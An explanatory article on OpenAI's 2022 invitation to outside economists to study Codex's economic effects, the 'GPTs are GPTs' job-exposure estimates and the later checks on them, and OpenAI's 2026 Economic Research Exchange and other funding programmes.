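# OpenAI's 2022 call for outside economists to study the effects of its models

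## What OpenAI offered outside economists in March 2022

In March 2022 the AI company OpenAI invited outside researchers to help it study the economic effects of its large language models. A large language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict which words are likely to come next. It can finish a sentence from its opening words and, with enough training, summarise a report or write software. OpenAI sold access to its models and decided who could use them and for what. Economists who wanted to measure the effects would therefore often need the company to provide access to the models, data on their use, or money. It has been an open question since the programme began how independent such research can be of the company that supports it.

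On 3 March, OpenAI (2022) published a Call for Expressions of Interest (the 2022 call), a web page with a form for researchers to fill in. A 21-page paper of the same date, *A Research Agenda for Assessing the Economic Impacts of Code Generation Models*, by Manning, Mishkin and colleagues (2022) (the research agenda), set out the programme of work. OpenAI announced both that day at the end of a long post about what it had learned from releasing its models, *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022). OpenAI also explained there why it wanted help. Customers had reported very large productivity gains in work such as copywriting and summarising, and these had sometimes contributed to job losses and sometimes to new jobs. OpenAI thought the effects on the labour market might already be significant, and admitted that it lacked "a good understanding of the net effects".

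### The authors and OpenResearch

Two of the agenda's five authors, Pamela Mishkin and Tyna Eloundou, worked at OpenAI. Gillian Hadfield was at the University of Toronto and Emily Eisner at the University of California, Berkeley. Sam Manning, who was joint lead author with Mishkin, worked for OpenResearch, a nonprofit laboratory.

In *YC Research* (2015), Altman, then president of the startup funder Y Combinator, announced the laboratory OpenResearch under the name YC Research and said he would give it $10 million of his own money. It took its present name in 2020 and is independent of Y Combinator, according to its *About us* page. One of its projects gave 3,000 people either $1,000 or $50 a month for three years, as Hinchliffe and Abrams reported in *Meet the woman running Sam Altman’s universal basic income study* (2024). Altman later became chief executive of OpenAI and kept his seat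 on the laboratory's board. The tax filings in ProPublica's *Open Research Lab Inc* list him as an unpaid director for 2022, when the laboratory paid Manning $144,000 as a research manager.

Elizabeth Rhodes, who directs OpenResearch, told Hinchliffe and Abrams that Altman had "given us total independence", and there is no sign in the filings or the agenda that he was involved in the paper. But OpenResearch, which was listed beside Manning's name, did have a tie to OpenAI.

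Manning and colleagues had also talked to many economists before they published the agenda and the call opened. They thank fifteen people for discussions of possible research, including Alex Bartik, a principal investigator on OpenResearch's cash study, and Daniel Rock, who a year later co-authored *GPTs are GPTs* (2023), an estimate of how much US work could be affected by language models.

### What Codex was

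The agenda is about one model, Codex (the 2021 model, not the later OpenAI product of the same name), which turned plain language into computer code. OpenAI made it by further training GPT-3, its general language model at the time, on billions of lines of public code from GitHub, a site where programmers store and share their work. A user might type the name and inputs of a function to find the *n*th Fibonacci number, and Codex would write the rest. It could also explain code, repair it, or write tests for it. Programmers could use Codex through OpenAI's programming interface (API) or through products such as GitHub Copilot, which suggested code as they typed.

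Chen and colleagues (2021) had tested Codex on 164 programming problems in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*. Each problem came with an average of 7.7 automatic checks that ran the model's code to see whether it worked. The team wrote the problems by hand because GitHub already held solutions to many published ones, and a model trained on those solutions would have looked better than it was. Codex solved 28.8% of the problems. Later models score far higher, but that result explains why the agenda treats Codex as something to practise on.

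### Why economic harm counted as a safety problem

Manning and colleagues give AI safety as a key motivation for the research. They concede that Codex as it stood did not threaten large-scale economic disruption, but future models might. To judge whether such a model is safe to release, a company must already know how to measure models' economic effects. Measurement should therefore start early, on a model whose effects are still modest, so that the methods, data and partnerships can carry over to later models.

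The harms they have in mind can come from a system that works as intended. A sudden fall in demand for some kind of labour puts people out of work, and research links job loss to years of lower earnings, worse health, family disruption and poorer schooling for the workers' children. As an example of harm to society as a whole, they cite work linking labour-saving machines to unrest in industrialising England. They propose the term "socio-economic safety" for this area. They also point out that *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a well-known 2016 paper mostly about accidents in machine learning, had already identified the economic consequences as a question that deserved dedicated research. The idea also appeared in other OpenAI work in July 2022, when Khlaaf, Mishkin and colleagues set out a way to identify the hazards of Codex, including economic ones, in *A Hazard Analysis Framework for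 Code Synthesis Large Language Models*.

Applying lessons from Codex to later models seems to be the weak point. The methods are more likely to carry over than the findings, because coders are an unusual group of workers, and the effects of a code-writing tool on them may be a poor guide to how a general tool would affect clerks or lawyers. Manning and colleagues expect effects to differ by use, place, firm and person, and want to study those differences, but they offer no test of whether a lesson from Codex holds for its successors.

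The research was to inform three kinds of decision:

- **Deployment:** whether, when and how a developer releases a system.
- **System design:** how a developer builds later models so that they do more economic good and less harm.
- **Public policy:** what governments do about the effects.

Two of these belong to AI developers, which for Codex meant OpenAI. An outside economist who took part would therefore produce evidence for the company's own choices as well as for the public. The agenda describes projected economic effects as one of many criteria a developer can use. OpenAI does not commit in it to delaying or changing a release because of what a study found.

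### The six areas of research

Manning and colleagues sort their questions into direct effects (productivity, employment and skills) and indirect ones (competition between firms, consumer prices and inequality). They stress that the indirect effects matter just as much, but research on them depends on findings about the direct effects. For example, researchers can't work out how Codex affects inequality until they know whose jobs and wages it changes.

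| Area | One of the questions | One of the proposed studies |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity | Which firms, workers and uses gain most? | Assign Codex at random to workers, teams or firms |
| Employment | Which coding tasks might Codex take over, and what would coders do instead? | Build datasets that match job tasks to what models can do |
| Skill development | Do students who learn with Codex acquire different skills? | Gather qualitative evidence from coding courses |
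| Competition between firms | When might adoption raise the risk of harmful monopolies? | Identify the kinds of firm that grow faster with Codex |
| Consumer prices | Does adoption change what a firm charges? | Develop a framework for measuring the effect on prices |
| Economic inequality | How does demand for labour shift across the income distribution? | Track wages at firms that do and do not adopt Codex |

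The employment study in the table is the proposal most like *GPTs are GPTs*, which also compared job tasks with the abilities of models.

Productivity is the clearest example of how OpenAI meant to turn a question into a study. Economists were puzzled that productivity had grown slowly through decades of rapid technical change, and they had little data from inside firms. One of the few studies the agenda could cite covered 5,257 firms that had filed AI patents and found that the patents raised labour productivity. It did not show what happens to firms that use AI without developing it. With Codex, researchers could study use more closely, by testing whether it saved programmers time looking up syntax, digging out old code or writing documentation, and which programmers benefited.

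The proposal is to assign Codex at random, because keen and able programmers may be the first to adopt a new tool, which would bias a simple comparison of users with non-users. Suppose a software firm has forty teams and a lottery gives Codex to twenty of them. The two groups should then be alike on average in everything except Codex, so the difference in their average output estimates its effect. Researchers can make the same comparison separately for junior and senior staff, or for different kinds of task, to see who gains. If the lottery picks individuals instead of teams, a programmer without Codex may borrow code from a colleague who has it, which shrinks the measured effect. Assigning whole teams avoids much of this problem but leaves fewer units to compare.

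The authors list the same design for employment and job quality, where effects are harder to measure. A firm whose coders become more productive might hire fewer of them, or might take on more work and hire more, and some of the effect will fall on competitors outside the experiment. The authors raise the possibility that Codex could lower demand for entry-level coders while raising it for senior engineers. They concede that they would need several hundred firms to isolate Codex's effect on competition, so they put the direct effects first.

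Such an experiment requires access to the tool and a firm willing to let a lottery decide who gets it. OpenAI controlled the access and knew the customers, which made its invitation useful to economists, but it was not the only route to such an experiment. *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023), a study of GitHub Copilot, cites the agenda. The citation shows that its authors knew of the agenda, but it is not evidence that the call produced the study.

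### How the call worked

OpenAI has edited the call's page since publishing it. The page is still dated 3 March 2022, but it names ChatGPT, which OpenAI released that November, and DALL·E 2, an image generator from April. OpenAI has also removed at least one sentence, which Bellassai (2022) quotes in *Will OpenAI’s code generation model revolutionize labor?*, a blog post from 30 March. It said that OpenAI did not expect that "current capabilities of Codex could threaten large-scale economic disruption", though future ones could. The agenda still has a very similar sentence, and is therefore firmer evidence of what OpenAI proposed in March. The details of who could apply and what they might receive come from the current page, and some may date from after 3 March.

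On that page OpenAI asked for submissions from "PhD-level researchers, including current doctoral students". The agenda was open to all the social sciences and named sociology, political science and labour studies alongside economics. Applicants filled in a form to express interest. Companies that used OpenAI's models could use a separate form to offer to contribute to research or sponsor it.

OpenAI did not specify exactly what successful applicants would get, and said it would tailor each partnership to the researcher. It mentioned a connection to its wider group of researchers, invitations to red-teaming exercises (in which people try to make a model misbehave so that its developer can find the faults), and grants of API credits, which are free allowances for using the models. An economist planning a randomised trial would most want introductions to OpenAI's customers, which the company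 said it "would like" to arrange later.

OpenAI said it would judge applicants on their background and experience, on how clearly they explained their wish to work with OpenAI, and on how clear their research interests were and how useful for decisions. For choosing among projects, Manning and colleagues give six characteristics that would earn priority. The project:

- helps build lasting partnerships for sharing data and doing research;
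- could inform decisions about releasing code-writing models, or influence public policy;
- helps separate the features of these models by their likely economic effects, as a guide to design;
- helps estimate what improved models would do to the economy;
- is unlikely to happen without OpenAI's support;
- is most likely to succeed if outside researchers lead it.

The last two characteristics are in tension, because a project with both is led by outsiders but cannot go ahead without OpenAI's help. The more closely a project fitted the list, the more it would depend on OpenAI. Each characteristic is reasonable on its own: a company should save its help for work that would not happen otherwise, and outsiders may be more credible or better at the job.

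Neither the call nor the agenda includes a budget, the number of researchers OpenAI meant to support, or the size of a grant of credits. Neither includes a commitment to provide data on how people used the models. Manning and colleagues hoped to get data from firms through OpenAI's partnerships, and "data sharing" is in the first of their criteria, but neither obliged anyone to provide data.

The two documents also contain no rule about publication. A researcher could not learn from them whether OpenAI would see a paper before it came out, whether it could ask for changes, or what would happen if the result embarrassed a customer. OpenAI may have settled these questions privately with each collaborator, so the lack of a written rule does not show that it claimed a veto, but nobody outside could check. Altman had been more explicit about his own laboratory in October 2015, when he wrote that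 its researchers would have "full discretion over when they're ready to release their work". OpenAI did put terms on data, independence and publication in writing for a later programme, the Economic Research Exchange, which it launched in June 2026 (OpenAI, 2026).

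## How "GPTs are GPTs" measured the work that language models could affect

In March 2023, a year after the call, three researchers affiliated with OpenAI and Daniel Rock, an economist at the University of Pennsylvania, published *GPTs are GPTs*, an estimate of how much US work language models could speed up. The title plays on two meanings of GPT, "generative pre-trained transformer", the kind of model behind ChatGPT, and "general-purpose technology", economists' term for an invention like the steam engine that spreads through the economy, keeps improving and leads to further inventions. *AI Exposure Scores* (Lund, Euyang and colleagues, 2026) describes the estimate as the most widely cited of its kind.

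### The link to the 2022 call

Three of the four authors, Tyna Eloundou, Sam Manning and Pamela Mishkin, had also written the research agenda. The fourth, Daniel Rock, was among the economists whom Manning and colleagues had talked to before publishing the agenda. The study followed the agenda's proposal to match job tasks to what models can do.

The study continued the agenda's work with mostly the same people, but there is no evidence that it came out of the open call. The acknowledgements in *GPTs are GPTs* do not mention the call, and an article about the study in Knowledge at Wharton, from Rock's business school, does not explain how he joined. He would have been an obvious person to ask anyway, because the study builds on an earlier scheme for rating how suitable work is for machine learning, and he had co-written research on that scheme.

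### How the team labelled the tasks

O*NET, a US government database, breaks occupations down into tasks. The version the team used covers 1,016 occupations and 19,265 tasks, each tied to one occupation. Online merchants, for example, email customers to confirm transactions. O*NET also lists 2,087 broader activities that several occupations may share, such as "execute sales or other financial transactions".

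The team defined exposure by one question: could a language model, alone or with added software, at least halve the time a task takes at equal quality? Quality counts as equal if the person who receives the work would not notice or care that a model had helped. Raters had to imagine a worker of average skill using OpenAI's most powerful model, which could take in about 2,000 words and knew nothing about the past year unless the user supplied it. They then chose a label:

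- **E0 (no exposure):** the model does not halve the time, or it lowers the quality. Repairing faulty products is E0 because it takes hands.
- **E1 (direct exposure):** the model alone, through an interface like ChatGPT, halves the time. Translating a text would qualify.
- **E2 (exposure with added software):** the model alone is not enough, but it is easy to imagine software built on it that would be. One example is a program that gathers a law firm's relevant cases and drafts a memo.
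- **E3 (exposure with images):** the task also needs a system that can read or create images. The team merged E3 into E2 in all its analyses.

E2 is a generous category because a task could qualify even if the software didn't exist yet. The instructions list negotiating a contract as E2 because each side could write out its position and a model could resolve the dispute. Prescribing allergy medicine is also E2, though a doctor would still have to make the final decision. Exposure therefore doesn't show whether a model will help or replace a worker, or whether anyone will use one for the task.

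The authors labelled the activities that clearly needed physical effort or dexterity. Contractors who had reviewed GPT output for OpenAI's work on alignment, which aims to make models behave as people intend, labelled the remaining activities and some individual tasks. An early version of GPT-4 separately labelled every task, using slightly different instructions. The authors treat the human labels as their main results.

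### From labels to scores

The team turned the labels into three scores for each occupation. If E1 and E2 stand for the shares of an occupation's tasks with those labels, then:

- α = E1
- β = E1 + 0.5 × E2
- ζ = E1 + E2

α is meant as a lower bound and ζ as an upper bound. β, the score that the team uses most, gives E2 tasks half weight because someone must first invest in the software.

Suppose an occupation has ten equally important tasks, of which two are E1, four are E2 and four are E0. Then α is 0.2, β is 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.4, and ζ is 0.6. (For many of its results the team also gave tasks that O*NET calls "core" twice the weight of "supplemental" ones.)

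β is easy to misread because the headline results describe it as a share of tasks, although it is an index. In the example, six of the ten tasks are exposed, but β is 0.4, so the occupation would not count as having half its tasks exposed. An occupation in which every task needed added software would score 0.5.

Those results are that about 80% of US workers are in occupations with at least 10% of their tasks exposed, and about 19% are in occupations with at least half exposed. Both use β. The second changes enormously with the choice of score:

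| Score | Average across occupations, human labels | Average across occupations, GPT-4 labels | Workers in occupations with about half or more of their tasks exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| α | 0.14 | 0.14 | 3% |
| β | 0.30 | 0.34 | 19% |
| ζ | 0.46 | 0.55 | 49% |

Every row covers the same workers and the same model. The rows differ only in how much weight the score gives to software that somebody could build, which raises the result from 3% of workers to 49%. *GPTs are GPTs*, in the version published in *Science* in 2024, gives a similar range in its abstract, estimating that 1.8% of jobs could have over half their tasks affected by models with simple interfaces, rising to just over 46% with current and likely future software. The abstract does not include the 19% figure.

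Exposure was higher in better-paid work. Rock told Knowledge at Wharton that this surprised him because people had tended to associate automation with lower-paid work such as clerical jobs. O*NET sorts occupations into five groups by how much preparation they need. In the lowest group, no workers were in occupations with a β above one half. In the fourth group, where a bachelor's degree is typical, 34.5% of workers were in such occupations, as were 26.5% in the top group. Survey researchers, writers and interpreters had some of the highest scores. Thirty-four occupations, including dishwashers, stonemasons and motorcycle mechanics, had no exposed tasks on any measure.

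### How far the raters agreed

The human raters and GPT-4 agreed on 80.8% of tasks about whether the model alone was enough (the α question). Much of this agreement could be chance, because each answered "yes" (the E1 label) for only about 15% of tasks. Two raters who answered "yes" that often at random would both say "no" about 72% of the time and both say "yes" about 2% of the time, so they would agree on roughly 75% of tasks. The correlation between the human and GPT-4 labels was 0.22, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. These figures also imply that GPT-4 gave the E1 label to only about a third of the tasks that humans labeled E1.

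Agreement was much better on ζ. The raters said "yes" about half the time, so chance would give about 50% agreement, but they reached 82.1%, with a correlation of 0.65. For β the correlation was 0.59. The raters could largely agree on which tasks a model might speed up given suitable software, but not on which tasks it could speed up by itself. The low estimates therefore use labels that the raters often disagreed about, while the high estimates depend on imagined software.

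Even the better correlations probably make the method look slightly better than it was, because the team had adjusted GPT-4's instructions to bring its answers closer to human labels. With a second, slightly different set of instructions, GPT-4's average score for an occupation fell from 0.33 to 0.26. Two raters could also agree and both be wrong, and nobody checked the ratings by timing workers on any of the tasks.

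The team called its 50% threshold "somewhat arbitrary" and expected actual time savings to be smaller than its estimates. Its annotators knew language models well but came from a narrow range of occupations, and labelling the tasks well would require people who do the jobs or know them in depth. When the annotators labelled an activity shared by several occupations, they mostly did not know which occupations those were. That is a problem for an activity like carrying out a sale, which an online merchant does on a computer and a casino cashier does in person. The team also wrote that if a list of tasks poorly describes how people do their jobs, its analysis "would largely be invalidated". The estimates cover only the United States and include no forecast of when, or whether, firms will adopt the technology.

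### Repeating the ratings with newer models

Later researchers have confirmed that the scores depend on the rater. Lund and colleagues, at the research arm of the AI company Cohere, report that Yin and co-workers gave the same instructions to three newer models, from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Average exposure differed by a factor of 3.6 across the models, which disagreed most about supervisors and about jobs that mix physical and mental work. If the only change since 2023 had been more capable models, the three should have given similar answers.

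*Nine Raters, One Index* (2025) used nine AI models to rate the exposure of British jobs. The models ranked the jobs in a fairly similar order but disagreed on levels. Depending on the model, the share of jobs with exposure above 0.5 ran from under 0.1% to 38%. Such ratings therefore support a comparison like "accountants are more exposed than electricians" much better than they support the kind of claim people quote, like "19% of workers have half their tasks exposed".

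Part of the agreement on ranking comes from the easy distinction between physical work and desk work. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026) built a new exposure measure around reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. Its scores had a correlation of 0.91 to 0.92 with β, but this dropped to between 0.38 and 0.43 when the comparison left out tasks that were too physical for the new measure. The set of tasks differed somewhat between the models doing the rating, which may account for some of the drop. The two measures agree much less about which kinds of desk work are most exposed.

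### Comparing the scores with actual use

By 2025 researchers could check the labels against records of how people used AI, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, did so with its own data in March 2026. Tasks labeled E1, which a model alone could speed up, accounted for 68% of Claude use, although only about 15% of all O*NET tasks had that label in the original study. Tasks rated as not exposed accounted for 3%. Use was heavily concentrated where the raters had expected a model to help most, which is the best evidence so far that the labels were meaningful.

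Many exposed tasks showed little or no use. In computer and mathematical occupations, 94% of tasks were within reach of a language model under the β measure, but Claude covered 33%. Authorising drug refills had the highest possible rating, but Anthropic had not seen anyone use Claude for it. The company lists legal limits and the need for special software and human checks among the possible reasons. Its data also exclude the use of competitors' models, so 33% understates overall AI use.

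In *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse*, an article for the Brookings Institution, researchers at the Budget Lab at Yale, a policy research centre, reported little correlation between Claude use and the exposure of jobs. This can be consistent with Anthropic's finding that nearly all use falls on exposed tasks, because use may still be low in many exposed jobs, particularly as coding dominated Claude chats.

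Two other projects suggest that some of the original labels were too high. *Who Counts as Exposed?* (2026) re-estimates the index, and 535 tasks originally labeled E1 and 3,149 labeled E2 now round to no exposure. These tasks include firefighters reporting conditions by two-way radio and lawyers presenting cases to juries, neither of which appears in the Claude data. But lower scores are not always closer to observed use. For data entry keyers, *Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors* (2026) reports observed exposure of 67.1%, compared with 89.3% from the 2023 scores and 39.4% to 51.5% from its own method.

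### Comparing exposure with employment

Changes in employment are harder to interpret as a test of the exposure labels. A task can be exposed because a model helps the worker, so the labels could be right even if no exposed job ever disappeared. Employment data can, however, test the common reading of exposure as a forecast of job losses.

The best-known evidence for that reading comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, in which Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) used monthly payroll records to follow millions of US workers at tens of thousands of firms through September 2025. In the most exposed occupations, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by 6% from late 2022, while employment of older workers rose by 6% to 9%. Trouble at particular firms could explain some of this, so they also compared more and less exposed workers within the same firm over the same period. Employment of young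 workers in exposed occupations still fell by 16% in relative terms. The losses were concentrated in occupations where people used Claude to automate work, while young workers' employment grew in those where people mostly used it to assist their own work. β does not distinguish between these occupations because it counts both kinds of use as exposure.

Researchers disagree about when the decline began. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that exposure did not predict young workers' employment in earlier years. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues, 2026) used the *GPTs are GPTs* scores and concluded that exposed jobs were already getting worse before ChatGPT's release. If that is right, ChatGPT cannot have started the decline, though it may have added to it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also caution that other factors may explain part of what they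 found. They revised *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* in August 2026, but the numbers above are from the November 2025 version.

Studies of the whole workforce have mostly found smaller effects. In an article for Brookings, the Yale researchers reported that the shares of workers in jobs with high, medium and low exposure had stayed steady over the 33 months after ChatGPT's release. They also found no rise in exposure among the unemployed. They acknowledged that their method could miss a small disruption, though it would detect a large one. Their October 2026 update again found no connection between AI use and employment or unemployment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026).

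Anthropic tested a measure that combines β with Claude use, giving more weight to automated use. It used a US government household survey to compare unemployment among the most exposed quarter of workers with that among the 30% who had no measured exposure. The gap had not changed significantly since ChatGPT's release, and the test could have detected a change of about one percentage point. For workers aged 22 to 25, however, the rate of starting new jobs in exposed occupations was 14% lower than in 2022, a barely statistically significant result. Occupations that scored higher on Anthropic's measure also had slightly weaker official projections of job growth to 2034, but β alone showed no such relationship.

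Slower hiring would explain how young workers could fare worse without mass layoffs. *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI* (Kaymak, 2026), a commentary from the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, found that unemployment had risen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, especially among the young. Workers in those occupations were taking longer to find new jobs but were not losing jobs faster. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) found no significant rise in unemployment among new graduates in the summer of 2026, compared with either older graduates or young people without degrees. It is therefore too early to treat a high exposure score as a prediction of unemployment, even for the group that economists worry about most.

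## How OpenAI's support for outside economists changed by 2026

### What came of the 2022 call

No one outside OpenAI can trace a particular finding to the 2022 call. OpenAI does not seem to have published a list of the researchers it chose, and no paper from 2022 to 2024 seems to acknowledge API credits, introductions or money from the call. This is only weak evidence that the call produced nothing, because researchers may have received help without mentioning it, and an acknowledgment in a footnote is easy to miss.

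OpenAI did work with outside researchers in those years. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) lists a "researcher access program" as one of the company's ways of monitoring the model's economic effects. The others were surveys of users and firms, and experiments on how workers perform harder tasks with a model's help.

BCG Henderson Institute (2024), the research arm of the consulting firm BCG, published one experiment of this kind in September 2024. Working with scholars from Boston University and OpenAI's Economic Impacts research team, it tested whether workers could use generative AI to do tasks beyond their own skills. This was close to what the research agenda had proposed, since a firm experimented on its own staff with outside academics and OpenAI as partners. There is no sign, though, that the academics joined through the call.

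Economists could also run such experiments without OpenAI's support. Merali (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, assigned 300 professional translators either one of 13 language models or no model. For every tenfold increase in the computing power used to train the model, translators finished their tasks 12.3% faster and earned 16.1% more per minute. Manning and colleagues had made it a priority in 2022 to find out what improved models would do to the economy, and the experiment answers that question for one occupation. Merali thanks Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder, and mentions no help from OpenAI. The experiment required access to models but not to any company's records of how customers used them. A study of real-world use would need those records, which only the companies have.

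A later acknowledgement is just as hard to connect to the 2022 call. *The Open Source Economic Index of AI Adoption and Capability* (2026) lists "a gift from OpenAI" and two grants from the US National Science Foundation, but does not name a programme for the gift.

### The economic research team's move in 2024

Until October 2024, OpenAI's economic research team was part of a team called AGI Readiness. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, which OpenAI defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Pamela Mishkin, joint lead author of the research agenda, led the economists. Miles Brundage, who had commented on drafts of the agenda, led AGI Readiness and advised the company's executives and board on how prepared OpenAI and the world were for AGI.

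Brundage left that month and wrote in *Why I’m Leaving OpenAI and What I’m Doing Next* that the economists would move under Ronnie Chatterji, the new chief economist. Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI was disbanding AGI Readiness and sending the rest of its staff to other teams.

Chatterji, a Duke University business professor who had coordinated the US government's $52 billion semiconductor programme, was OpenAI's first chief economist. According to OpenAI (2024), he would study growth, job creation, the effects of building AI infrastructure and long-term labour market trends. The company also expected the work to help it serve its developers and help businesses "grow and compete".

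The research agenda treated economic harm as a safety problem and expressed hope that findings would inform decisions about releasing models. The announcement of Chatterji's appointment mentions neither idea, but a hiring announcement is not a research plan, so the omission doesn't show that the team abandoned either one.

The team's own later account, OpenAI's *The “How” and “Why”*, is better evidence. In it, the economists say that they study the labour market, how firms adapt to AI, and the economic effects of further technical progress, including AI that improves itself. They describe their purpose as informing workers, businesses and policymakers, and do not mention advising OpenAI on its releases.

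### Two collaborations in 2025

In July 2025, OpenAI (2025) announced that Chatterji would work for 12 months with Jason Furman of Harvard University and Michael Strain of the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a think tank in Washington. They would develop a research agenda and ways to measure AI's effects on jobs and productivity. OpenAI planned to house the project in its new Washington "Workshop", which would also host training and product demonstrations for people with an interest in the economy. Unlike in 2022, OpenAI did not issue an open invitation to join.

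The second collaboration, *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), tracked the growth and use of ChatGPT's consumer plans from its launch in November 2022 to July 2025, using data that no outsider could have collected. According to OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT*, the outside co-author was Harvard economist David Deming, and the others were from OpenAI's economic research team.

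By July 2025, around 10% of the world's adults had adopted ChatGPT. The share of messages unrelated to work had grown from 53% to more than 70%, though work messages also grew steadily. Practical guidance, information-seeking and writing made up nearly 80% of conversations. Early users had been disproportionately male. Among users whose first names suggested a gender, the share with typically feminine names rose from 37% in January 2024 to 52% in July 2025.

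OpenAI says the data covers 1.5 million conversations. The HBS AI Institute, a Harvard Business School centre that Deming is associated with, describes a sample of about 1.1 million from May 2024 to June 2025, so the larger figure may include additional samples. The researchers removed identifying details and had language models sort the messages into categories, and no researcher saw what users had written.

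The study covers only consumer plans, so it leaves out business subscriptions and software built on OpenAI's models. This matters for its finding that programming made up a small share of use, because coding dominated Claude chats. An economist with only one company's records could easily mistake its customers' habits for those of AI users in general.

### How the Exchange works

In June 2026, OpenAI (2026) launched the Economic Research Exchange, its first programme for outside economists with published funding amounts and written terms. It presented the Exchange as a way to formalise and expand its existing collaborations, and did not mention the 2022 call. Applicants had until 5 July to submit a proposal of up to three pages, and OpenAI promised decisions by the end of July.

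OpenAI asked for proposals on ten questions:

- which occupations AI is helping, displacing or expanding;
- how employers change hiring and redesign jobs;
- how AI affects households outside paid work;
- how it changes teaching and students' choices;
- who is not benefiting, and why;
- what it does to small businesses and independent workers;
- its economic effects in public services;
- how it changes science and innovation;
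- whether it concentrates markets or makes firms dependent on a platform;
- how to measure its economic value.

In the first question, OpenAI asks researchers to move "beyond AI exposure", the measure that its own staff had made famous with *GPTs are GPTs*. Research on the ninth could produce findings awkward for OpenAI, which runs one of the platforms that firms might come to depend on. Consumer prices, one of the six areas in the 2022 agenda, are not on the list, although OpenAI said it would consider other topics.

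Each project gets a one-time grant of $25,000 for the lead researchers and $7,500 a month for a research assistant or contractor. If the monthly payment runs throughout, the support comes to:

- **Six months:** $25,000 + 6 × $7,500 = $70,000
- **Twelve months:** $25,000 + 12 × $7,500 = $115,000

OpenAI later chose 14 projects, which at those rates would cost it $980,000 if all ran for six months and $1.61 million if all ran for twelve. OpenAI described the terms as preliminary, so the signed contracts may differ.

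The data are probably worth more to an economist than the money. Researchers can use approved records of how people use OpenAI's products, but OpenAI will never share conversations. On the application form, OpenAI asks how detailed the records need to be, what the unit of analysis is, and whether the project would link the records to outside data.

Those details determine what a project can find out. Suppose an economist wants to know whether ChatGPT leads small firms to hire fewer people. Usage records might show which firms use it and how much, but not whom they hire, so the economist would have to link them to payroll or tax records. Supplying only regional totals would protect users better, but would make it much harder to separate the effect of ChatGPT from other differences between regions. To learn what the firms used ChatGPT for, the economist would probably have to rely on automated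 categories like those in *How People Use ChatGPT*, with no way to check them against the messages.

OpenAI also encouraged applicants to support claims about cause and effect with more than correlations. A project can test an intervention or use quasi-experimental variation, where something outside the users' control gives a tool to some people and not others, much as a lottery would. The 2022 agenda had relied more on actual lotteries.

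The visiting researchers or their assistants must do the analysis themselves. OpenAI's economists help define the project and get the data approved, but they will not extract data or run analyses for the visitors, which saves the company's small team a lot of work. Whoever does the analysis may have to pass a technical screening first.

Researchers must agree on milestones, such as fixing the design, getting the data, finishing an interim analysis and drafting the results. They must also share intermediate findings with OpenAI's economists, join periodic discussions and write at least one piece, which can be as short as a memo.

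The table compares these terms with those on OpenAI's current page for the 2022 call.

| | 2022 call | 2026 Exchange |
|---|---|---|
| Eligibility | PhD-level researchers, including doctoral students | No degree requirement; priority for researchers with relevant publications or unique data |
| Money | Possible API credits; no cash amount | $25,000, plus $7,500 a month for an assistant |
| Data | None promised | Approved usage data, never conversations |
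| Obligations | None stated | Confidentiality, milestones, interim findings, a written output and publication review |

The change in eligibility may matter more than it appears to. A doctoral student with a good idea fitted the 2022 criteria well. The same student could still apply in 2026, but would be competing with people who had already published in the area or who held exclusive data.

### The first researchers

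OpenAI announced the first cohort on 5 August 2026, listing 14 projects by 19 people. Eleven of the projects have at least one researcher at a US university. The other three are led by Andres Algaba of Vrije Universiteit Brussel, Antonin Bergeaud of HEC Paris and Yasuhiro Tamba of Seinan Gakuin University in Japan. The US-based researchers include Anders Humlum of the University of Chicago, Edward Miguel of the University of California, Berkeley, and Daniel Björkegren of Columbia University.

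Björkegren's work gives some idea of the cohort's research. OpenAI published a conversation between him and Chatterji about what AI could change for low- and middle-income countries, in which he discussed a study that followed about 500 teachers. It is unclear whether his project for the Exchange continues that study.

None of the fifteen people whom Manning and colleagues thanked in 2022 is in the cohort, so the Exchange does not look like a continuation of the earlier network. Some of the fifteen may have applied unsuccessfully or had no interest.

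Two other arrangements bring academics closer to the company. Annie Liang of Northwestern University, Avinash Collis of Carnegie Mellon University and Prasanna Tambe of the Wharton School are economists in residence. They work part-time on OpenAI's team, where they lead their own research and contribute to the company's. Three doctoral students, from MIT, Berkeley and Harvard Business School, contribute to OpenAI's research as visitors. All six keep their university affiliations, but they are less clearly outside researchers than the people in the Exchange because they work as part of OpenAI's team.

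### Think-tank grants and other companies' programmes

OpenAI funded a separate set of 14 projects in August 2026, mostly to develop policy. According to OpenAI's *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (2026), the grants total $1 million in cash and up to $1 million in API credits, and more than 400 people and organisations applied. Each six-month project receives an average of about $71,000 in cash, almost the same as the Exchange offers for six months. The recipients will report results in 2027.

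Chalfant (2026) reported in *OpenAI funds new think tank projects* that the US recipients came from across the political spectrum. They include the Tax Foundation, which will study how governments could raise revenue if AI changes the balance between wages and profits, and the Progressive Policy Institute, which will design benefits that workers keep when they change jobs. AEI, where Strain works, also received a grant. Several projects have little to do with economics, such as one on sharing information about biological risks from AI. OpenAI had promised the grants in April, when it published its own ideas for economic policy and offered to support others in testing and challenging them.

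Microsoft's programme, the AI Economy Institute, is on its third group of researchers. The 23 members of the 2026 group will study how leading firms adopt AI and how this affects jobs, skills and regional economies. Microsoft's *New cohort of AI Economy Institute Fellows to examine frontier AI firms* gives no grant amounts but reports more than 800 responses to the institute's calls for proposals. Frank Nagle of MIT, one of the institute's advisers, was among the fifteen people Manning and colleagues thanked in 2022.

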